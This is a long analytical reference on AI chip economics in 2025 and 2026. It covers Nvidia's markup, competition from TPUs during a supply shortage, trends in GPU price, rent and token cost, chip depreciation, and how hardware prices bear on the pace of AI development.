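### Can more TPUs lower prices during a shortage?

More TPUs are unlikely to force Nvidia to cut its prices while demand for accelerators exceeds supply. Suppose the industry can make 100 accelerators, 65 by Nvidia and 35 by its rivals, and buyers want 130 at current prices. If Google gets enough memory and packaging from Nvidia's suppliers to make ten more TPUs, and Nvidia makes ten fewer GPUs as a result, buyers are still 30 short. If the suppliers expand so that Google can make ten more without reducing Nvidia's output, buyers are 20 short. In both cases, Nvidia can sell everything it makes without a discount until the industry can make 130 or demand falls to match supply.

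Moving memory from Nvidia to Google could leave the world with less computing power, even though Google's chips are cheaper. For each gigabyte of memory, Nvidia's Vera Rubin has about twice the peak 4-bit speed of Google's TPU 8t and reads data about twice as fast. This comparison is rough, because real workloads do not reach peak speed and Vera Rubin uses an expensive new type of memory.

Competition may be weakening Nvidia's market power without lowering its margin. Suppose again that a chip sells for $100 and costs $25 to supply. At an elasticity of 2, market power accounts for 50 points of the 75% margin and scarcity for the other 25. If TPUs then become a better substitute and the elasticity rises to 4, market power accounts for only 25 points. As long as enough buyers still want the chip at $100, scarcity accounts for the other 50 and the margin stays at 75%.

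The change would become visible when the shortage ended. The price would then fall to $50 with an elasticity of 2, or to about $33 with an elasticity of 4. Nvidia's high margin in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that TPUs haven't harmed the company.

### Have buyers with alternatives got better terms?

The clearest case involving Nvidia is OpenAI in 2025. By June, OpenAI had begun renting TPUs through Google Cloud, hoping to reduce inference costs, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Turns To Google's AI Chips To Power ChatGPT And Other Products*. Huang responded quickly, and Nvidia and OpenAI then reached a new agreement, according to 龙, citing The Information. OpenAI also said it had no active plans to use TPUs for its products (Kumar, 2025, *OpenAI sticks with Nvidia, holds off on Google's AI chips*). In September, Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI.

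The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the threat to use TPUs helped OpenAI. Nvidia had other reasons to invest in one of its most important customers. OpenAI needed the money to buy more chips, and it got an investment instead of a lower price. The threat was also weaker than it looked, because Google was not renting OpenAI its most powerful TPUs. The deal took much longer than expected. Reuters reported that the talks had dragged on for months while OpenAI looked for other chips for some of its inference work.

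OpenAI's deal with AMD is better evidence that a large buyer can get something valuable, since AMD gave up shares to win the order. But the concession came from AMD, which needed a well-known customer to show that its chips could compete with Nvidia's. Nvidia didn't have to match the offer to keep selling everything it could make.

Anthropic has used its position to get offers of up to $42 billion in financing from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, according to Forlini. Broadcom's notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic can let build up instead of paying in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If it borrowed the full $42 billion and paid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. The financing helps Anthropic get chips sooner than it could by paying cash, but the interest uses up part of what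 it saves by choosing TPUs.

The size of a buyer's order may affect the price it pays Nvidia more than having an alternative does. SemiAnalysis' estimates for a rack of 72 B200s range from $3.2 million to $3.5 million depending on the type of buyer, a difference of about 9%, according to Epoch AI. Hyperscalers generally pay less than the average customer, and they include Microsoft, which relies mainly on Nvidia, as well as Google and Amazon, which have their own chips. The price difference may come mostly from networking equipment, for which neoclouds pay much more.

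Renting TPUs does not seem to have got Apple an unusually good price from Nvidia. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million for each rack of Blackwell Ultra GPUs, compared with HSBC's estimate of about $3 million, though the racks may have differed in what they included.

Anthropic is the best test of whether alternatives protect a buyer, because it can run its models on TPUs, Trainium and both Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs. It built software that assigns each job to a suitable chip, and says this keeps its costs down and makes it less dependent on any one supplier. Yet in the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5 billion on short-term computing and went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Its computing costs rose 77% in three months, while its revenue rose 47%.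 Four kinds of chip gave Anthropic more places to look for capacity, but it still had to pay heavily to get enough at short notice.

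## How the price of computing power has changed

The change in the price of computing power depends on whether a company buys GPUs, rents them or pays for tokens. Buyers of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs get roughly 30% to 40% more speed per dollar each year, but renting a given GPU cost much more in 2026 than in late 2025. Tokens became cheaper despite the higher rents, because each GPU now produces many more of them.

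### Speed per dollar of purchase price

Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted growth trends to 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. Their speed at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, which is growth of 62.3% a year. Their release price doubled every 5.03 years, or 14.8% a year. Since

1.623/1.148 = 1.41,

a dollar bought about 41% more speed each year. The team also fitted a trend to speed per dollar directly and got 40.8%, even though it had to leave out about a third of the GPUs because it could not find their prices. For the fastest GPU of each year, the gain was only about 37%, because the prices of the best chips rose by 22.7% a year.

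When speed per dollar rises by 41%, the price of a given speed falls by 29%, since 1/1.41 is 0.71. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *To Store or To Regenerate?*, found a similar fall of 30% by fitting a trend to Epoch AI's hardware data, which they used to work out when generating an AI image again would become cheaper than storing it. Their figure is easy to confuse with Epoch AI's own estimate, which is a 30% gain in speed per dollar.

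| Estimate | Yearly gain in speed per dollar | Yearly fall in the price of a given speed |
|---|---|---|
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | 41% | 29% |
| Zheng and colleagues, 16-bit | 43% | 30% |
| Zheng and colleagues, lowest precision of each chip | 69% | 41% |
| Epoch AI, 16-bit | 30% | 23% |
| V100 (2017) to B200 (2024), 16-bit | 28% | 22% |

The last row uses prices from Zheng and colleagues, who put a trillion 16-bit operations a second at $92 on the V100 and $16 on the B200. The row's figure is lower than their overall trend, probably because the V100 already had tensor cores. Those circuits, together with the 16-bit hardware Nvidia had added a year earlier, made its GPUs about ten times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic. A trend that starts before 2016 includes this jump. Epoch AI measures tensor cores separately from a GPU's ordinary circuits, and it also covers many less common chips.

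Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that the two kinds of circuit belong in one trend because they share the chip's limited space. That makes sense for describing the past, but a gain of about 30% a year is a safer forecast because Nvidia's introduction of tensor cores was a one-time improvement.

All these estimates use peak speeds and release prices, so what large customers really pay may have followed a somewhat different trend.

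### Lower precision speeds up the trend and memory slows it down

Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, so each new low-precision format sharply lowers the price of an operation. This is why Zheng and colleagues find that the price falls 41% a year when they count each chip at its lowest precision. Nvidia's claim of a 1,000-fold gain in speed over eight years also relies partly on this effect. It compares 19 trillion operations a second on the P100 in 2016, using 16-bit numbers, with 20,000 trillion on Blackwell in 2024, using 4-bit numbers and sparsity. The shorter format accounts for a factor of four and sparsity for a factor of two. Without them, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year instead of 138%.

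A new number format benefits a buyer only if the buyer's models still work well with fewer bits. The format also can't keep shrinking, since two more halvings would take it from four bits to one.

GPU memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic speed. Its size doubled every 3.29 years and its speed every 3.41 years. Per dollar, size grew by 9.0% a year and speed by 7.8%, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. At that rate, memory speed per dollar takes about nine years to double, compared with two years for arithmetic speed per dollar. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) did little to change this. It improved faster than the ordinary graphics memory in older GPUs, but GPUs that use it also cost more.

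Suppose a job spends half its time on arithmetic and the other half waiting for memory. After four years on these trends, the same money buys 3.9 times the arithmetic speed and 1.35 times the memory speed. The cost of the job falls to

0.5/3.9 + 0.5/1.35 = 0.50

of what it was. A job that needed only arithmetic would cost about a quarter as much as before. One that only waited for memory would still cost about three-quarters as much.

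### How much of the change came from Nvidia's markup?

The price of a given speed is the production cost of that speed multiplied by the markup. If F is the chip's speed, then

P/F = (C/F) × (P/C).

The table applies this to three generations, using the estimates of price and production cost from earlier in this reference.

| | H100 | B200 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $24,000 | $32,000 | $55,000 |
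| Production cost | $2,500 | $6,400 | $9,800 to $12,200 |
| Markup | 9.6 | 5 | 4.5 to 5.6 |
| Price per 16-bit petaflop | $24,300 | $14,200 | $13,800 |
| Production cost per 16-bit petaflop | $2,500 | $2,800 | $2,500 to $3,100 |
| Price per 8-bit petaflop | $12,100 | $7,100 | $3,100 |
| Production cost per 8-bit petaflop | $1,260 | $1,420 | $560 to $700 |

From the H100 to the B200, the price per unit of 16-bit computing speed fell by 41%, while the production cost per unit rose by about 12%. On these figures, the entire fall in price came from a lower markup. But the H100's production cost is uncertain. SemiAnalysis' estimate of the margin is consistent with a cost as high as $3,600, in which case lower production costs and a lower markup would each explain about half of the fall. The B200's production cost also covers 2.4 times as much memory, which the price per unit of speed doesn't take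 into account.

The markup hardly changed from the B200 to Vera Rubin. The price of 16-bit speed barely fell, but the price of 8-bit speed fell by 56% because Nvidia designed the new chip mainly for low precision. More expensive memory could undo much of that drop. If HBM4 cost $53 a gigabyte, as Bernstein expects for 2027, a Rubin GPU would cost at least $20,000 to make, and its production cost per 8-bit petaflop would be only about 19% lower than the B200's.

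Nvidia reports its gross margin only for the company as a whole. That margin was 78.4% in the quarter ending in April 2024. By the quarter ending in October 2026 it had fallen to 74.8%, according to the press release reprinted by TechPowerUp. The markup (price divided by cost) therefore fell from 4.6 to 4.0, or about 6% a year. These figures include networking and gaming products, so they are only a rough guide to the markup on AI chips.

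Nobody outside Nvidia knows what most of its older chips cost to make, so the full trend since 2007 cannot be split in the same way. But a change in markup could explain only a small part of it. At 40.8% a year, speed per dollar grew more than 400-fold over 18 years. A seller that charges five times what a chip costs to make can cut its price by only 80% before its profit is gone, and on the long-run trend the price of speed falls that much in less than five years.

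### H100 rents fell for two years and then rose

H100s were very scarce in 2023, and cloud companies charged roughly $4 to $8 an hour for one. Rents then dropped as Nvidia shipped more H100s and began to replace them with Blackwell chips, and by late 2025 an H100 cost around $2 an hour. According to Nishball and colleagues, one-year contracts were cheapest in October 2025. By May 2026 they cost 40% more.

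Reported prices for later in 2026 depend on who measured them. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports figures from Ornn, a trading platform for computing power. The October figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Measure | H100 price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | Ornn | $2.69 |
| 7 September | Ornn | $3.28 |
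| 16 October | Completed rentals from neoclouds | $2.74 |
| 12 to 18 October | Median advertised price | $3.53 |

The two October figures differ by 29%. The lower one gives more weight to large rentals, which probably get discounts. The higher one is the median of 36 advertised prices from 34 companies for customers who want a GPU immediately. Ornn's figure ranged from around $2.50 to more than $3 within 30 days, so one month's change is weak evidence of a trend, although the direction since late 2025 is clear. All four prices are below the usual range for 2023.

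Renters also pay more for memory. In September, Ornn's price for an H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory, was $4.56 an hour, 39% more than for an H100.

### Long contracts are much cheaper

*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what customers pay for a year's use of a one-megawatt site under contracts of different lengths. The last column gives the equivalent price per GPU-hour, assuming that each GPU and everything around it draws two kilowatts.

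| Contract | Length | Yearly price per megawatt | Rough price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's short contracts | 3 to 6 months | about $40 million | $9.10 |
| Recent contracts at IREN, a neocloud | 3 years | over $20 million | over $4.60 |
| Nvidia's contract with IREN | 5 years | $18.2 million to $18.7 million | $4.20 to $4.30 |
| Average at Nscale, another neocloud | 5 years | $13.5 million | $3.10 |
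| Microsoft's contract with IREN | 5 years | $9.7 million | $2.20 |

In October 2026 Jensen Huang put the revenue of a one-gigawatt data centre at $40 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors point out that this figure matches only the price of short contracts. An owner who wants a tenant for five years has to accept between a quarter and just under half of that.

Some of the five-year contracts may have been signed before rents rose, but the gap also suggests that owners expect rents to fall. If short-term rents started at $9.10 an hour and then fell by 40% a year, they would average $4.20 over five years, about what Nvidia pays IREN. Owners also accept a lower price for the security of a long contract, so they probably expect rents to fall by less than 40% a year.

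### Do independent prices support Nvidia's claims?

Kress told investors in November 2026 that customers were renewing multiyear Hopper contracts at up to twice the original price, and that B300 rents had risen by more than 60% since the chip's launch. Both figures come from East Money's AI-assisted translation of the call. A separate report on the call, 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), gives the same figure for Hopper.

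The B300 claim is plausible because rents for the B200, a closely related chip, seem to have risen by a similar amount. In June 2026 two cloud companies charged $4.99 to $5.89 an hour for a B200. Ornn put the price at $6.75 in September. By 28 November a B200 cost $9.52 and a B300 cost $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). These sources measure prices differently, but together they suggest that B200 rents rose by 60% to 90% in five months.

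The Hopper claim is probably true of some contracts but not of the typical one. If an H100 contract doubled in price when it was renewed at one of the October prices, it must have started at between $1.37 and $1.77 an hour. That is cheap even for late 2025, so few contracts can have started that low. The claim is more plausible for the H200, also a Hopper GPU, because a contract renewed at $4.56 an hour would have started at $2.28. Kress also said "up to" twice the price, which describes the largest increase rather than the average.

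Within two weeks of the call, the shortage showed signs of easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Parekh reports that Anthropic handed back chips and that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell GPUs from $15.50 an hour to about $11. He also expects new limits on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to free up capacity for American labs.

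In the week to 28 November, B300 rents dropped by 5.7%, but rents for the B200, H200 and H100 all rose. SpaceX's new price was close to the market price of a B300, so the company may simply have been charging too much before. A few weeks of mixed prices make it less certain that rents will keep rising, but they do not show that the shortage is over.

### How long do old chips keep their value?

Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, which accountants call depreciation. A $24,000 chip costs $8,000 a year if the company expects it to last three years, and $4,000 a year if it expects six. In 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that large technology companies were overstating their profits by overestimating how long their AI chips would last.

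The H100 has lasted well in the four years since its release. Suppose its owner rents it out for 80% of the hours in a year at $2.74 an hour and spends 60 cents an hour, whether or not it is rented, on power, space and upkeep. The owner then makes about $14,000 a year, more than half of what Nvidia originally charged for the chip. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, even GPUs of the Ampere generation, which came out in 2020, were still in full use.

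But the H100 would rent for much less if newer chips were easy to get. Nishball and colleagues calculate that a neocloud could rent out Vera Rubin for 28 cents an hour per 8-bit petaflop and still earn its usual return. An H100 has about two petaflops, so customers who care only about peak speed would pay no more than 55 cents an hour for it. That would not cover the 60 cents of running costs, so the owner would do better to switch the chip off. If the main competition were Blackwell Ultra at 70 cents per petaflop, the H100 could still rent for about $1.40 an hour.

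The shortage has therefore kept old chips valuable for longer, but their value could fall quickly once the shortage ends. Burry's argument looks wrong for H100s bought in 2022 and 2023, because their owners have already earned good rents for several years. It could still prove right for chips bought in 2026, because they will compete with Vera Rubin and its successors for most of their working lives.

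Limited electricity could also shorten the time a chip stays in use. Based on figures from Zheng and colleagues, an A100 uses 2.9 times as much energy per 16-bit operation as a B200. An owner with spare power can keep an A100 running as long as the rent covers its costs, but an owner without it has to remove old chips to power new ones, and may do so while the old ones are still profitable.

### Why tokens get cheaper while rents rise

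Kress said on the same call that token prices had fallen by almost 60% since May. A company that sells tokens charges roughly

rent per GPU-hour/tokens per GPU-hour × the company's markup.

If the rent on a GPU rises by 60% but the GPU produces four times as many tokens, the price of a token falls by 60% at the same markup, since 1.6/4 is 0.4.

Gains of this size are realistic, since Nishball and colleagues found that better software alone produced a 14-fold gain on B300 GPUs. Few companies will have gained that much in six months, because many already used some of the software and still run older chips.

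Kress did not say which models her figure covers. An average across many models, such as the one in Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, can fall when cheap new models are added, even if no existing model's price changes.

In November 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a third of the price of earlier Opus models. Nishball and colleagues estimate that its gross margin on running its models then rose from 38% to over 70% in the first months of 2026, even though GPU rents were rising. Better software and newer chips made this possible, although some of the gain came from customers switching to more expensive models.

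Customers often pay less per token than these list prices. An AI agent working on a long task repeatedly sends the model much of the same text, and Anthropic charges only 50 cents per million for input tokens it has stored from an earlier request. SemiAnalysis' own agents read about 300 tokens for every token they write, and more than 90% of what they read is stored text. At exactly 90%, a million input tokens cost 95 cents, and the output tokens add about 8 cents. Nishball and colleagues put the real average for Opus 4.7 at 99 cents per million tokens.

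### Better models lower the price of a given result

Token prices don't reflect improvements in the models. A new model may cost the same per token as an older one but solve a problem that used to need a more expensive model. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues therefore measured the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming in *The Price of Progress* (2026). They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the price per token, and kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten per year.

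To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models. Anyone can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the computing they need. Hardware prices improve by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 per year. After dividing by that, the researchers attribute a factor of about three per year to better algorithms, which include better training data and more efficient model designs. Hardware and algorithms together give a factor of about four, and competition among companies with closed models would account for most of the rest.

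The estimate of algorithmic progress may be somewhat too high because it could include some of the effect of falling GPU rents. Gundlach and colleagues corrected for the purchase price of chips, but most companies that serve open models rent their GPUs, and rents fell for most of the period. Rents began to rise just as the period ended, so the same method might find slower progress in 2026.

The most capable models have become more expensive to use, even though the price of any given level of ability has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because the models were larger and generated more tokens before answering. About half of the apparent progress over time on the science test coincided with higher spending per run.

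Cheaper tokens can also push rents up. Suppose a GPU produces four times as many tokens as before, and the lower price leads customers to use eight times as many. AI companies then need twice as many GPU-hours, and if the supply of GPUs has less than doubled, they bid up the rent. Kress gave this explanation for the rise in rents. As evidence, she said that weekly token use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, had grown 3.5-fold in three months.

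Nishball and colleagues put more weight on the arrival of useful AI agents around December 2025, which made customers willing to pay more for computing. Both explanations fit the rise in rents. But the price of achieving a given test score was already falling quickly in 2024 and 2025, while H100 rents were also falling, so cheaper tokens alone are unlikely to explain why rents started rising.

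## What chip prices and markups do to the pace of AI development

Nvidia's markup probably does little to slow AI while chips are scarce, because a lower price would not produce more of them. If supply were unlimited, halving Nvidia's prices would give its customers about 43% more computing power for the same money. The world's computing power grows by roughly that much in under four months. Most of this growth comes from companies spending more, so cheaper chips would matter much more if spending stopped growing. Google avoids Nvidia's markup on its TPUs, yet its models fell behind in 2026 before catching up.

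### Most of the growth comes from spending

The world's total computing power from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, which means it doubles every seven months. That growth has two sources:

growth in computing power = growth in spending × growth in speed per dollar.

Speed per dollar on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs rises about 1.4-fold a year, so spending must have grown about 2.4-fold (3.3/1.4). Because the two factors multiply, logarithms give the share of each. Better hardware supplied

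ln 1.4/ln 3.3 = 28%

of the growth, and higher spending supplied the other 72%.

The split is rough because the two figures measure different things. The 3.3 figure is for the 8-bit speed of chips from several companies, while the 1.4 figure is for the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs alone. The 3.3 figure also covers all the chips in the world, but the identity works best for the chips bought in one year. The total and the yearly purchases grow at the same rate only if growth is steady. In 2025 total computing power tripled, while newly installed computing power grew 2.7-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

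Some of the growth may also come from the fact that Epoch AI's data for Nvidia's rivals starts later. Epoch AI's older series for Nvidia alone, from 2019 to the end of 2024, shows growth of 2.3-fold a year. On that trend, better hardware would account for 40% of the growth.

The split between spending and hardware also changes from year to year. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped about 890,000 H100s and H200s in 2023 and 2.7 million in 2024, at an average price of $25,000 in both years. Buyers got three times as many of these chips by spending three times as much. In 2025 Nvidia's customers moved to Blackwell, and hardware contributed more. Hyperscalers raised their capital spending by about 70% that year. With the usual 30% to 40% gain in speed per dollar, that would have bought 2.2 to 2.4 times as much new computing power, less than the 2.7 times that Epoch AI found. But a B200 has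 about 1.7 times the 8-bit speed per dollar of an H100, so a complete switch would have bought 2.9 times as much. Neoclouds and other buyers may also have increased their spending faster than hyperscalers did.

Since spending supplies most of the growth, the pace of AI development depends on how long companies can keep increasing their spending. Google planned to spend about $200 billion on data centres and equipment in 2026. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, said that summer that AI revenue could not yet support the industry's capital spending, according to 鲍 in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*.

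### What if Nvidia halved its prices?

Suppose Nvidia's prices fell from four times its costs to twice its costs, which would halve them if its costs stayed the same. The same money would buy less than twice as much computing power, because a data centre also needs buildings, cooling and electricity. If Nvidia's products make up 60% of the total cost, a site that used to cost $100 would cost $70, so the same money would buy 1.43 times as much.

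The 60% figure is a reasonable guess. Nvidia's products could make up two-thirds of the cost of a one-gigawatt Vera Rubin site ($40 billion of $60 billion), before counting the electricity the site will use over its life.

To express a gain in months, let k be the factor by which computing power rises. At 3.3-fold growth a year, the world needs

12 × ln k/ln 3.3

months to grow that much anyway.

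| Case | Computing power for the same money | Months of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Markup falls to 2, chips are the whole cost | 2.00 times | 7.0 |
| Markup falls to 2, chips are 60% of the cost | 1.43 times | 3.6 |
| Nvidia sells at cost, chips are 60% of the cost | 1.82 times | 6.0 |
| Markup falls to 2, supply is fixed | no change | 0 |

Even if Nvidia gave up its entire gross profit, its customers would gain only about six months of growth in computing power. This would be a one-time gain, because computing power would then go back to growing at its old rate from a higher level.

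The worldwide gain would be smaller, because Nvidia supplies only about two-thirds of new computing power. If its customers got 43% more and everyone else got the same amount, the total would rise by 28%, or two and a half months of growth.

Cheaper chips could attract more spending. At an elasticity of 1.33, the value that Lerner's rule gives for a 75% margin, halving the price would raise the number of chips Nvidia sells about 2.5-fold, equal to about nine months of growth. But some of those chips would replace ones from Google or AMD, so the world's total supply of AI chips would grow by less than Nvidia's sales.

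If the supply of chips is fixed, a price cut only changes who makes the profit. A neocloud that paid half as much for its GPUs would still charge the market rent, because the supply of GPUs for rent would not change. The neocloud would keep the difference, and a frontier lab that rents from it would save nothing. Lower GPU prices would also give memory makers no new reason to build factories.

### How much faster would research go?

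More computing power speeds up research less than proportionally, because research also needs people and ideas. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI model, describes a simple formula for this. If L is research labour and C is the computing power used for research, progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45.

With the same labour, 43% more computing power would make research 17% faster, and doubling it would make research 37% faster. These estimates come from a formula whose exponents are guesses. The formula also leaves out the computing power a lab uses to serve customers, which brings in money for more research.

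Barlark also describes an attempt to use this formula to explain why research at Anthropic has sped up. In that estimate, AI tools account for 44% of the acceleration and extra computing power for 36%. The calculation assumes that Anthropic can buy more computing power without driving up the price. During a shortage it probably can't, in which case AI tools account for a larger share.

### The markup as a tax on AI

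In *The Tax You're Paying on a Chip You Never Bought*, the technology columnist Cringely (2026) calls Nvidia's margin a tax on the whole AI economy. His best evidence is how much large companies spend designing their own chips to avoid it. He also reports that the image-generation company Midjourney cut its monthly computing bill from $2.1 million to $700,000 by moving from GPUs to TPUs.

Nvidia made about $120 billion in pre-tax income in the United States in the year to January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026). That was after paying for its research. At the B200's price, and if chips are 60% of the total cost, $120 billion would buy about 5 million H100-equivalents. The world added roughly 13 million in 2025, so buyers could have had nearly 40% more with that money if the industry had been able to make them.

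Lower prices would also let a developer with a fixed budget use more computing for each answer, which Gundlach and colleagues linked to better test scores.

Cringely writes mainly about who pays the markup. He argues that people who live near data centres pay part of Nvidia's margin through their electricity bills, but this argument is weak. Their bills have risen because data centres use so much power and need new substations. If Nvidia's chips were cheaper, companies would probably build more data centres and push the bills up further. Cringely discloses that he co-founded a company that aims to run many AI queries on ordinary processors, so he has a business interest in persuading readers that accelerators cost too much.

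### Profits that pay for research and factories

The opposite view is that high profits now bring better and more plentiful chips later. It draws on the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who argued in 1942 that the profits of large, dominant firms help pay for innovation. Nvidia's behaviour fits this argument fairly well. It releases a much faster chip almost every year, and it has promised to buy $390 billion of parts, which encourages its suppliers to expand.

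Research spending alone does not justify a fourfold markup, though. If Nvidia had sold its products at twice their cost in the year to January 2026, it would still have made a gross profit of about $62 billion, more than two and a half times what it spent on research, sales and administration.

The argument is stronger for factory capacity, because Nvidia has to order parts before it knows how many chips it will sell. Suppose the parts for one more chip cost $25 and are worthless if the chip doesn't sell. At a price of $100, Nvidia gains $75 if the chip sells and loses $25 if it doesn't, so ordering the parts makes sense if the chance of a sale is above 25%. At a price of $50, Nvidia would gain only $25 from a sale, so the chance would have to be above 50%. A high markup therefore makes Nvidia willing to order more parts while demand is uncertain, and its suppliers can build more factories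 because of those orders.

Once parts are plentiful, Nvidia may use its market power to limit the supply of chips, ordering fewer parts than it would need to meet all the demand at a lower price. High profits at the memory makers encourage them to build new factories, whatever Nvidia charges.

Nvidia also returns some of its profit to AI developers as investment. It has put nearly $50 billion into frontier labs, which spend much of their money on computing. Cringely sees this as money going in a circle and warns that one company's failure could hurt all the others. The pace of AI depends more on whether the investment leads to more chips. In a shortage, the money mostly helps the labs that receive it outbid others, although the prospect of more orders may persuade suppliers to expand.

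### Why price matters less in a shortage

The investment firm Bridgewater (2025) expects companies to "spend whatever it takes" on computing power to keep up in AI. If so, chip prices hardly affect how much they try to buy, and the pace of AI development depends on how many chips the industry can make.

Google is a useful test because it does not pay Nvidia's markup on its TPUs. Fortune (2025) reported that Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, told staff in November 2025 that the capacity serving its AI products had to double every six months. That would be a thousandfold increase in five years. Better software can provide part of that increase, but Google still could not get all the computing power it wanted. It now rents some from SpaceX, according to Epoch AI.

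Anthropic's deal with SpaceX shows how much a lab will pay to get computing power quickly. Epoch AI reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for one data centre and part of another, which was more than it had spent on all its computing in 2025.

The evidence for 2026 supports this view better than the idea of a tax. Nvidia could not fill all its orders, so it was not holding back chips to keep prices high. Anthropic and Google also kept looking for more capacity even though both could use cheaper TPUs. But the price could affect smaller companies and university researchers, who have tighter budgets. And if supply catches up with demand, Nvidia's markup will start to limit how many chips companies buy.

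### What happens when frontier labs use most of the world's chips?

Frontier labs have been able to grow faster than the chip industry because other companies use most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's lab and SpaceX's lab add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Nvidia and its rivals had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the five labs used 38% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running, and the labs used about half.

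According to Epoch AI, the rest goes to smaller developers, companies that run open models, robotics, biology and the systems that recommend posts and videos, among other uses. Even Google and Meta, which together own about a third of the world's AI computing power, may give their frontier labs only about half of what they own.

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total grew threefold. OpenAI therefore gained partly by increasing its share. Epoch AI works through an example in which the top two labs start with 20% of the total and keep growing at these rates. After t years, their share is

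20% × (4/3)^t.

The labs' share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Soon after that, the labs would have no more share to gain, and growth in their computing power would have to slow from fourfold to threefold a year unless the industry sped up chip production. At the slower rate, their computing power would double every seven and a half months instead of every six.

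In practice the slowdown would probably begin earlier, because many companies have already rented capacity under long contracts. A lab can pay them to give it up, but the price rises as the lab buys more, because the companies that value their chips least give them up first. Epoch AI thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic already helped push GPU rents up by about 30% in early 2026.

Fourfold annual growth in computing power would soon cost too much to sustain. Epoch AI suggests the world might spend $1 trillion on AI data centres and equipment in 2027. With speed per dollar rising 1.4-fold a year, spending would then have to grow 2.9-fold a year, to $2.9 trillion in 2028 and $8.2 trillion in 2029, around 8% of today's world economy. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be possible only if AI greatly sped up the economy.

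At that point money would replace chip supply as the main limit, and Nvidia's markup would matter more. If yearly spending stopped growing, the computing power companies add each year would grow only as fast as hardware improved, by a factor of 1.4 a year. A price cut that let companies buy 43% more computing power would then equal about a year of growth instead of less than four months.

Large labs would also have more bargaining power if they bought most of the chips, because a chipmaker that relies on two or three customers would lose much of its revenue if one left.

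### Does avoiding Nvidia's markup help Google's models?

Google pays roughly half as much for computing on its own TPUs as it would on Nvidia's GPUs, and it owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Yet by Epoch AI's estimates, Google's frontier lab had no clear lead in computing power over OpenAI, which rents GPUs whose price includes Nvidia's markup.

Google DeepMind has to share TPUs with the rest of the company. Google expected just over half of its AI computing power to go to its cloud business in 2026, according to Epoch AI. That includes computing power for business customers' use of Gemini models and chips that Google rents to other AI developers. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) estimate in the SemiAnalysis article *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* that Google is selling Anthropic more than a fifth of the TPUs it ships between July 2026 and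 the end of 2027. Anthropic rents hundreds of thousands more.

These sales make TPUs cost DeepMind more than they cost to produce, because Google gives up a sale when it uses a chip for Gemini. Kan and colleagues expect Google's cloud business to earn almost $200 billion a year from TPU sales and other companies' AI by the end of 2027. They estimate Gemini's revenue at $12 billion a year in mid-2026. Google's managers therefore have a strong financial reason to sell TPUs to DeepMind's competitors.

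Kan and colleagues say Meta and SpaceX rent out spare capacity on terms that let them take it back for their own researchers. Google can't easily do this because it sold much of its capacity under long contracts.

### Gemini's fall and recovery

Google had its own chips throughout 2025 and 2026, but its position in AI changed several times. Late in 2025, after the release of Gemini 3, Bridgewater called Google the clear leader. *Google doesn't need the LLM crown* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Google's best models were six months behind on coding by August 2026. Kan and colleagues ranked Gemini eighth or ninth and thought it had practically no chance of reaching the frontier again.

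They were proved wrong within eight weeks, when Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google's new model had matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its index of AI ability. The new model scored 53, compared with 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's previous model of that class.

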